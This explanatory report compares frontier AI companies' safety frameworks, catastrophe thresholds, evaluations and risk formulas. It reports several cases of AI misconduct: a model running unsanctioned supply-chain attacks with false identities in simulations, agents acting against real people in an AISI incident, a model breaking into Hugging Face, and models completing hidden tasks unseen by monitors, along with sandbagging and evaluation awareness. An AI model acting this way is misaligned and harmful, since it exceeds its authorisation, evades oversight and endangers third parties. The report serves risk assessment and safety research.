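In its policy, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches the lower threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The policy gives no starting probability and does not define "significantly". If the yearly chance of such harm were 1 in 100,000 and a model tripled it, readers could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the risk would have tripled but would still be only 3 in 100,000.

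This recommendation is also weaker than Anthropic's earlier promises. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that one company's pause could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. It now presents its thresholds as industry-wide recommendations and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including automated filters on what the model will answer, and expects to meet its own recommendation at the lower threshold.

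Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Read strictly, "expected harm" includes probability, so this wording is closer to describing a risk than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but the threshold does not specify an amount of expected harm. The Forum also found that Google reserved the right to make its adoption of the protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

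According to the Forum's June 2025 description of Meta's framework, the company looks for abilities that are "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario", such as doctoral-level proficiency in biology. It then rates the model's risk as moderate, high or critical based on how it plans to release the model. The same model could therefore receive a higher rating if Meta planned to publish its weights instead of keeping it on the company's own servers, because anyone could copy and modify published weights.

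| Framework | Harm it is aimed at | Threshold for biological or chemical weapons | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Attackers not "significantly more likely" to succeed; no figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Meaningful help to novices, compared with 2021 tools | Risk "sufficiently" minimised; no figure |
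| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | The same as in April 2025 | Company estimates probability; no figure |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Implied by "expected"; no figure |
| Meta, as of June 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes | Abilities essential to a threat scenario | No figure |

When companies put numbers in a threshold, the numbers measure the speed of AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both companies can compare these figures with their own records. They describe their weapons thresholds with adjectives instead of numbers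 because they have no comparable records of AI-assisted mass killings.

The frameworks also differ in the baseline from which they measure a model's contribution. OpenAI uses 2021 and Anthropic uses 2023, and both baselines stay fixed as models improve. Microsoft and Meta compare a new model with what is available at the time. Microsoft includes models with downloadable weights in that comparison, and Meta includes other companies' frontier models. A moving baseline shows what the new model changes, but the Forum warns that it can allow "risk creep". If ten models are released in turn and each makes a successful attack 5% more likely than the last one did, the risk grows by 63%, even though each model is measured as adding only 5%. A moving baseline also fits poorly with SB 53, whose exclusion for public information does not apply when the only other source is another foundation model.

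### Between 50 deaths and thousands

OpenAI's April 2025 definition of severe harm still appears to be in force. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company needed a broader approach. But OpenAI was still applying the existing framework's thresholds in September, and the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a replacement.

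If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's definition starts at about 40 times SB 53's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure. A gas attack that killed 300 commuters or a cyberattack that destroyed $40 billion of industrial equipment would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's definition is broader in that it counts economic damage beyond lost property and does not require a single incident.

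How much this gap matters depends on whether smaller catastrophes take less skill. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry covers help with any known threat, so it would probably catch a model that could help a novice carry out the gas attack. In cybersecurity, the High threshold includes automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model that could beat only weak defences might fall short of it and still cause $1 billion of damage at one badly protected company. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures address many harms too small to meet its definition, but those measures are not tied to these thresholds.

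OpenAI addressed the statutory figures in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This wording omits serious injuries, which the statute counts, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would not meet OpenAI's casualty figure. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach.

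OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework replaces High and Critical with three tiers of capability. In biology and chemistry, Tier 2 repeats the old High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the old Critical one. The Tier 3 wording for cyberattacks is also unchanged. OpenAI cut the number of deaths it was guarding against by a factor of about 40 without moving these levels. Perhaps an attacker needs the same help to kill 60 people as to kill 6,000, which is plausible for a contagious disease but much less so for a chemical weapon. Or OpenAI may never have derived the levels from a number of deaths, since the framework contains no calculation connecting the two.

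OpenAI changed the consequences of reaching a level more than it changed the levels themselves. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such requirement for Tier 3. It commits OpenAI only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it doesn't define. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and OpenAI has designated the vaguer Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose, so a court would find it harder to enforce the halt.

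Anthropic also kept the statutory figures out of its main policy. It announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), posted thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and refers readers to such compliance documents for the legal thresholds. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, one of the routes to harm that SB 53 lists, so Anthropic has to cover that route elsewhere. Both companies responded to the law by adding a document rather than recalculating the thresholds in their main policies.

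### What happened when a model crossed a Critical threshold

OpenAI applied the if-then structure to its Astra model in 2026. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored Astra's actions for signs of danger, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules.

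Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It did this partly because of Astra and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The company released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described in the system card as its first model at that level.

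The episode is good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI accepted delays and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But the April 2025 framework had defined the Critical threshold without specifying what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI worked out its requirements once Astra was close to the threshold, when it was still developing the model but already had a commercial reason to release it. The conditions for release, which the company had left open, mattered more to the public's safety than the threshold did.

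### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 companies with risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how it identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

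Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity only partly explains the low scores. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which the researchers understand as the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions.

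The scoring criteria explain only part of this result. They came from a risk management proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the researchers. A company that deliberately avoids probabilities will do badly on a definition that includes them, but the researchers also looked for measurable qualitative conditions and found few. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, though neither document states a numerical tolerance for catastrophic risk.

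Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders cannot examine it or notice when the company loosens it. For example, when Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, readers could see that it had withdrawn a promise to pause, but not how much additional risk it was now willing to accept, because neither policy specified an amount.

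### Whether a capability threshold can stand in for a risk

Developers have two good reasons to prefer capability thresholds to probabilities. First, they can test before release whether a model has reached a threshold, for example by giving it a hardened computer system and seeing whether it breaks in. No such test could confirm or refute an estimate that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Second, thresholds avoid false precision. The Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often draw on historical failure rates, while numerical estimates of AI risk usually come from consulting experts. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million, publishing an average would suggest knowledge that neither has.

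The claim that thresholds can be tested has become harder to defend as models have improved. A model that fails basic laboratory questions is plainly below a threshold for expert help, but one that answers most of them correctly could be above or below it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also states in its current policy that it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Someone still has to decide whether a test score amounts to "meaningful" or "significant" help.

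The more basic objection is that staying below a threshold does not keep the risk below any particular level. Suppose 500 people a year would attempt a chemical attack, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing more than 50 casualties. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose a new model gives novices help that its developer considers too slight to cross the threshold. It raises each attacker's chance to 3 in a million, and its encouraging answers persuade another 500 people to try. The yearly chance rises sixfold, to about 1 in 330, even though the developer has correctly reported that the model is below the threshold. A more capable model might add almost nothing to the risk if only a few hundred vetted scientists could use it.

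A defender of capability thresholds could reply that a threshold is meant to give early warning, and that a developer can set it low enough to leave a margin of safety. This works well when a model clearly lacks an ability that an attack requires, because the number of would-be attackers then hardly matters. Until about 2025, OpenAI's main argument for the safety of its models was that they lacked such abilities. It wrote in the Preparedness Framework that the models' own limitations had "given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. OpenAI can no longer rely on that argument in cybersecurity for a model such as Astra, so the case for release depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

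The frameworks are least exact about how much assurance safeguards must provide. A critic of OpenAI's safeguard standards complained, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If a company's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, whether the remaining 1% is acceptable depends on how many such requests arrive, how many of the people behind them could carry out an attack, and how many victims there would be. A capability threshold includes none of those quantities, so a developer has to estimate them separately to compare its model with the figure of 50 casualties.

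## What evaluations before release can and cannot show

Developers and outside testers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Each one provides evidence about only one or two of the steps by which a model could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

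| Evaluation | What testers measure | Link it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Correct answers to hard questions | Whether the model has expertise that an attacker lacks |
| Uplift trial | People's success with and without a model | Whether an attacker could turn that expertise into results |
| Cyber range | Attacks completed on a simulated network | Whether the model could do the technical work of a hack itself |
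| Behaviour test | Harmful actions that nobody requested | Whether an attack could begin without a human attacker |
| Safeguard test | Harmful requests that succeed | Whether an attacker could get the model's help at all |

None of these evaluations measures how many people would attempt an attack or how many victims it would have.

### Knowledge benchmarks and expert ratings

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with a scoring scheme. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts had averaged 0.221.

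That is good evidence that the model can give expert-level answers to written virology questions when no safeguard intervenes, but much weaker evidence that a user could follow those answers in a laboratory. The test also no longer distinguishes between strong models. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the current version, but Opus 5 was ahead by 0.59 to 0.56 on the older one. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful.

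Automatic grading can add errors. In another biology benchmark, Mythos 5.1 had to design DNA sequences that would pass the security checks of companies selling synthetic DNA, and it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic says the grader may fail some designs that would work and pass some that wouldn't, and it plans to retire the test.

Experts can judge a whole plan instead of separate answers. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The panel was small and its opinions differed widely, so the choice of experts could easily change the result.

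### Trials that compare people with and without a model

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with a model's help than with the tools they would otherwise use. The best way to measure it is to assign people at random to work with or without a model, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

Models give novices a large uplift on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks the experts had taken.

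The results in a physical laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers (automated filters) that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. All of them received safety training and a four-hour course on using models, but no training in laboratory technique.

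The participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Only four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference of about 14 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to +28). The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task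 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

There are probably several reasons why the gain was fourfold on a computer but small or absent in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In the molecular cloning task, models often recommended the wrong materials. Much of the laboratory work also depends on seeing and handling things, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

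*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, made a similar comparison for hacking. Participants had several levels of skill, and half of them had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half did not. The group with AI tools generally had no statistically significant advantage in completing three whole attacks. Models have since become able to carry out whole attacks without a person, so this result is poor evidence about a model released in late 2026.

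Some evaluations ask participants what they could have done without a model, which is cheaper than recruiting a second group but less reliable. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs did. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026. In two scientific exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders never rated a plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, but complains that the company has not said what score would have shown that it had.

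### From one trial to a chance of 50 casualties

The main result of the laboratory trial informs a single link, which is whether a novice can do the laboratory work. The success rate was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. Because only nine people finished the core tasks, the uncertainty is large. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, starts with a 95% confidence interval for each group, which is 2.0% to 12.6% with models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. It then combines them:

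Lower limit = −1.4 − √[(5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²] ≈ −9.9

Upper limit = −1.4 + √[(12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²] ≈ +6.9

The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A rise of 7 points from 6.6% would roughly double the success rate.

The trial rules out a large effect measured in percentage points, but not one measured as a ratio. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that success would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or by 21.6 points. The upper limit of 7 points excludes a rise that large for these participants, tasks and models. But the planned rise would also have roughly doubled the success rate, and the trial does not exclude a doubling, because the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

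For estimating the risk of a catastrophe, the ratio of the two groups' success rates is more useful than the difference in percentage points. If the laboratory work is a necessary step and nothing else changes, doubling the share of attackers who can do it doubles the chance of a catastrophe, however low the initial share. On that assumption, the trial's results are consistent with anything from the model cutting the risk by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate, the researchers would have needed about 350 people in each group.

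An analyst who wanted the yearly probability of an incident with more than 50 casualties would still need to know:

- How many people would attempt an attack, with and without models. The researchers gave every participant the same tasks, so their results cannot show whether a model would encourage more people to try.
- How often attackers would get past the safeguards. The trial used models without classifiers, which most attackers could not easily obtain from these companies.
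- How likely an attacker would be to complete the remaining steps. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials, make something dangerous and release it without getting caught.
- How far the harm would spread. Many releases might injure nobody, while a few might injure thousands, depending on the agent, the place and the medical response.

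These quantities also depend on one another. Someone able to finish the laboratory work is probably better than average at the remaining steps, so an analyst could not simply multiply the population's average success rates for each step.

### Simulated cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, testers can measure whether a model could do the technical work itself by having it attack a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with weaknesses to find and exploit. Taking over such a network requires dozens of steps in the right order, so success on a range is better evidence that a model could carry out a real attack than correct answers to questions about hacking.

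The Last Ones, one of several ranges run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI has since reported that a later checkpoint of the same model (a version saved after further training) succeeded in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, that rise could be luck. But the later checkpoint was also the first to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

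AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that the simulated company network had no deliberate weaknesses and went through a security design review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, solved the range in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That result is consistent with a true success rate of roughly three-quarters or more on that network. AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user of the released product should not get the same results.

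A simulated network is also easier to attack than a well-defended real one. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of adding defenders. AI agents attacking several simulated networks succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, and 0% to 55% of the time after other AI agents were added as defenders.

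Anthropic's tests with the Firefox web browser have a similar limitation. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit, code that uses a software flaw to take control of the program, in 245 of 250 trials. But Anthropic had left out outer defences that an attacker would also have to get through, including the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains damage from a successful attack.

Undefended ranges are still relevant to the $1 billion threshold, because a criminal can look for the company with the worst security, and some real companies may be no harder to attack than a range. The larger gap is between controlling a network, which a range tests, and causing a given amount of damage. Taking over a small firm's computers might cost the firm a few million dollars, while the same skill used against a manufacturer or a widely used software supplier could cost far more. A range score does not show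 which target an attacker would choose.

### Harmful actions that nobody requested

The laws also cover harm from a model that acts without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. A range cannot show how likely a model is to start an attack on its own, because the tester has asked it to attack. Behaviour tests address this by giving the model a legitimate task and recording whether it does something harmful while carrying it out.

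Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI asked it to complete cybersecurity evaluations in a fully simulated setting, which another AI system generated during the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its instructions more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The model created false identities to put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

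AISI chose scenarios similar to earlier incidents and disabled the classifiers that would normally block such activity, so that figure isn't the chance that GPT-6 Astra would attack someone while doing ordinary work. The comparison with older models is more informative than the percentage, since all of them faced the same kind of test. The result also fits what has happened outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test and found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters.

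A model that acted against its developer's wishes would also have to avoid detection to do much harm. Anthropic uses the LinuxArena test to measure how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitoring system catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it, while Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings against an older, weaker monitor. Anthropic judged that the new model was not significantly better at undermining its current oversight. These results measure ability, so a risk assessment also needs evidence about how often a model would try to hide something.

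### Whether safeguards resist misuse

Safeguards against misuse usually come in two layers. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check the conversation and can block it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the layers of safeguards separately. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio received several versions of the model on 26 October, three weeks before release. In one test, an early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a corrected version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

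If SecureBio had tested only the complete product, it would have seen perfect refusals and missed that anyone who got past the classifiers would meet little further resistance. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so a test before release can lead a company to fix a problem as well as describe it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5.5, which, without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests to carry out computer tasks less often than any other model in the comparison.

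Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for Anthropic:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a second, less capable model |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

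These results are good evidence that an ordinary user could not easily misuse the model for hacking, but weaker evidence that a determined group could not. Trajectory Labs tested for 74 hours, less than two working weeks for one person, and would probably have missed a way around the safeguards that took 1,000 hours to find. Criminals could spend that long and then share the method with others. The four exploits that involved a second model show why testing one product by itself is not enough, although Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results unaided.

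The safeguard results determine which capability results matter. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a cyber request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifiers work, the public gets roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, but anyone who defeats them gets the ability of Mythos 5.1, which developed 245 of 250 Firefox exploits. A risk estimate therefore needs both levels of ability and the chance that someone defeats the classifiers.

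### The direction of the errors

A model looks less capable than it is when elicitation is weak, meaning that it isn't given the good instructions, suitable tools and computing power it needs to perform at its best. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so the novices were not getting all the help available. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would not necessarily have improved results.

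Computing power has a clearer effect on scores. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance kept rising as they used more computing power during the test, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a small computing budget may therefore succeed on a larger one, and a government or a rich criminal group could afford to spend more than the testers did. Refusals also lower scores. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training, but it still occasionally refused or underperformed.

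A saturated test, on which models score close to the maximum, can no longer show how much better a new model is. Anthropic has stopped reporting CyberGym, a test of reproducing software flaws, for this reason. Researchers also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two models with equal scores on a saturated test may therefore pose very different risks. A high score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the test was too easy or unrealistic from the start.

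A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. It could deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or take more care than usual to refuse harmful requests. Either would make the risk look too low. A behaviour test can also make the risk look too high. If GPT-6 Astra treated AISI's scenarios as a game, it may have attacked more freely than it would have attacked real projects, although the July incident is a reason not to rely on that explanation.

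Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But the company also found the model unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, which is one of the places testers look for signs of deception. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

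Differences between trial participants and real attackers can make the estimate too low or too high. Hong and colleagues barred participants from asking other people for help and from studying outside the laboratory sessions. An attacker could join a group, hire a trained technician or work for two years instead of eight weeks, so the trial may understate what attackers can do. It may also overstate it, because the participants had free equipment and no fear of arrest, and most were university students, who may be better at laboratory work than the average would-be attacker.

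Changes after release can make an accurate result out of date. On 29 September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it. A model that can work for days without supervision has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers questions. Safeguards change too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The main aim was to stop blocking harmless health and education questions, but tests of the old filters no longer apply to the current product. Developers can also strengthen safeguards after release, so these changes do not always increase the risk.

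### When a negative result rules something out

A negative result can rule out a danger when the model fails at something the attack requires. This holds only if the testers removed the safeguards, made a serious effort to get the model's best performance, and used a test that leaves room for higher scores. If a model could not find its way through a small undefended network under those conditions, testers could safely conclude that it could not take over a well-defended one by itself, though it might still help a skilled human do so.

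Conclusions from these evaluations can quickly become outdated. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that models scored near zero on hard hacking tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models did even better. A developer that relied on a test from six months earlier could therefore be wrong about its new model, even if the test had been excellent.

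A statistically insignificant difference in a trial is a much weaker negative result. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Their result gives reasonable grounds for doubting that mid-2025 models turned most novices into capable virologists, but a developer cannot rely on it to report that its 2026 model adds nothing to the risk. The researchers also warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

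If testers fail to break a model's safeguards, an attacker may still break them, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If testers succeed, they have proved that the safeguards of the tested version can be broken. The same asymmetry applies to capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes prove that it can take over a network like Zero Energy, but 12 failures would have left open whether better instructions or a larger budget would have helped.

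When test results are inconclusive, the developer has to choose a default. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that could operate a computer for its user, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its High threshold as a precaution. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which concerns new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It still believed that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

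Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, this time citing specific weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It restricted access to advanced biology anyway. Observed weaknesses are better evidence that a model is below the threshold than the absence of a high score. How strong that evidence is depends on how long the weaknesses last and whether an attacker could make up for them by recruiting one competent biologist.

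## Calculating the chance of an incident above the threshold

A developer needs a risk model to turn evaluation results into an estimate of catastrophic risk. A risk model is a chain of events leading from an AI model's capability to real harm, with a number attached to each link. None of the three acts requires one, but all of them define a catastrophe as harm above a fixed amount in a single incident. An exceedance probability matches this definition because it is the chance that harm exceeds a given amount within a given period. The acts do not specify a period, so an analyst has to choose one, usually a year.

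### From attempts to a yearly probability

The simplest version has three inputs. N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q is the chance that a successful attempt exceeds the outcome threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Their product is r, the average number of qualifying incidents in a year:

r = N × p × q

A rate can be greater than 1, but a probability cannot. If incidents occur independently of one another and at a steady rate, their number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, under which the chance of a year without an incident is exp(−r). The chance of at least one is therefore:

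Yearly probability = 1 − exp(−r)

For rare events, the rate and the probability are almost the same. A rate of 0.01 a year, for example, gives a 0.995% chance of at least one incident in a year. As incidents become more common, the probability falls further below the rate. A rate of 1 a year gives a 63% chance of at least one incident, because some years have several and others have none.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of producing a working weapon, a 20% chance of getting it to the target undetected, and a 10% chance that it works as intended. Each figure applies only to attackers who have completed the step before, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. If ten people try each year and 30% of successful attacks exceed the threshold, the expected number of incidents above the threshold per year, r, is 0.006. Suppose a company then releases an AI model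 that doubles the chance of producing the weapon, and later adds a safeguard that removes 80% of the increase.

| Case | Calculation | Yearly rate | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10 × 0.002 × 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.60% |
| Model without safeguard | 10 × 0.004 × 0.3 | 0.012 | 1.19% |
| Model with safeguard | 0.006 + 0.2 × 0.006 | 0.0072 | 0.72% |

The chance of an incident depends heavily on the period chosen. At a steady rate of 0.012 incidents a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 11%.

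The 80% in this example is a reduction in the added risk. A safeguard that stops 80% of attackers may reduce that risk by much less. Suppose that without the model, two of the ten attackers are skilled and each have a 0.6% chance of success, while the other eight each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.2%. If the safeguard stops the eight but not the skilled two, the model doubles the skilled attackers' chances. The rate is then 0.0096, and the safeguard has removed only 40% of the added risk.

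The Poisson assumption can fail too. If someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards and four groups use it in the same month, incidents will come in clusters. For the same average rate, clustering lowers the chance that a given year has any incident, but the years that do have incidents will have more of them on average.

### How errors multiply

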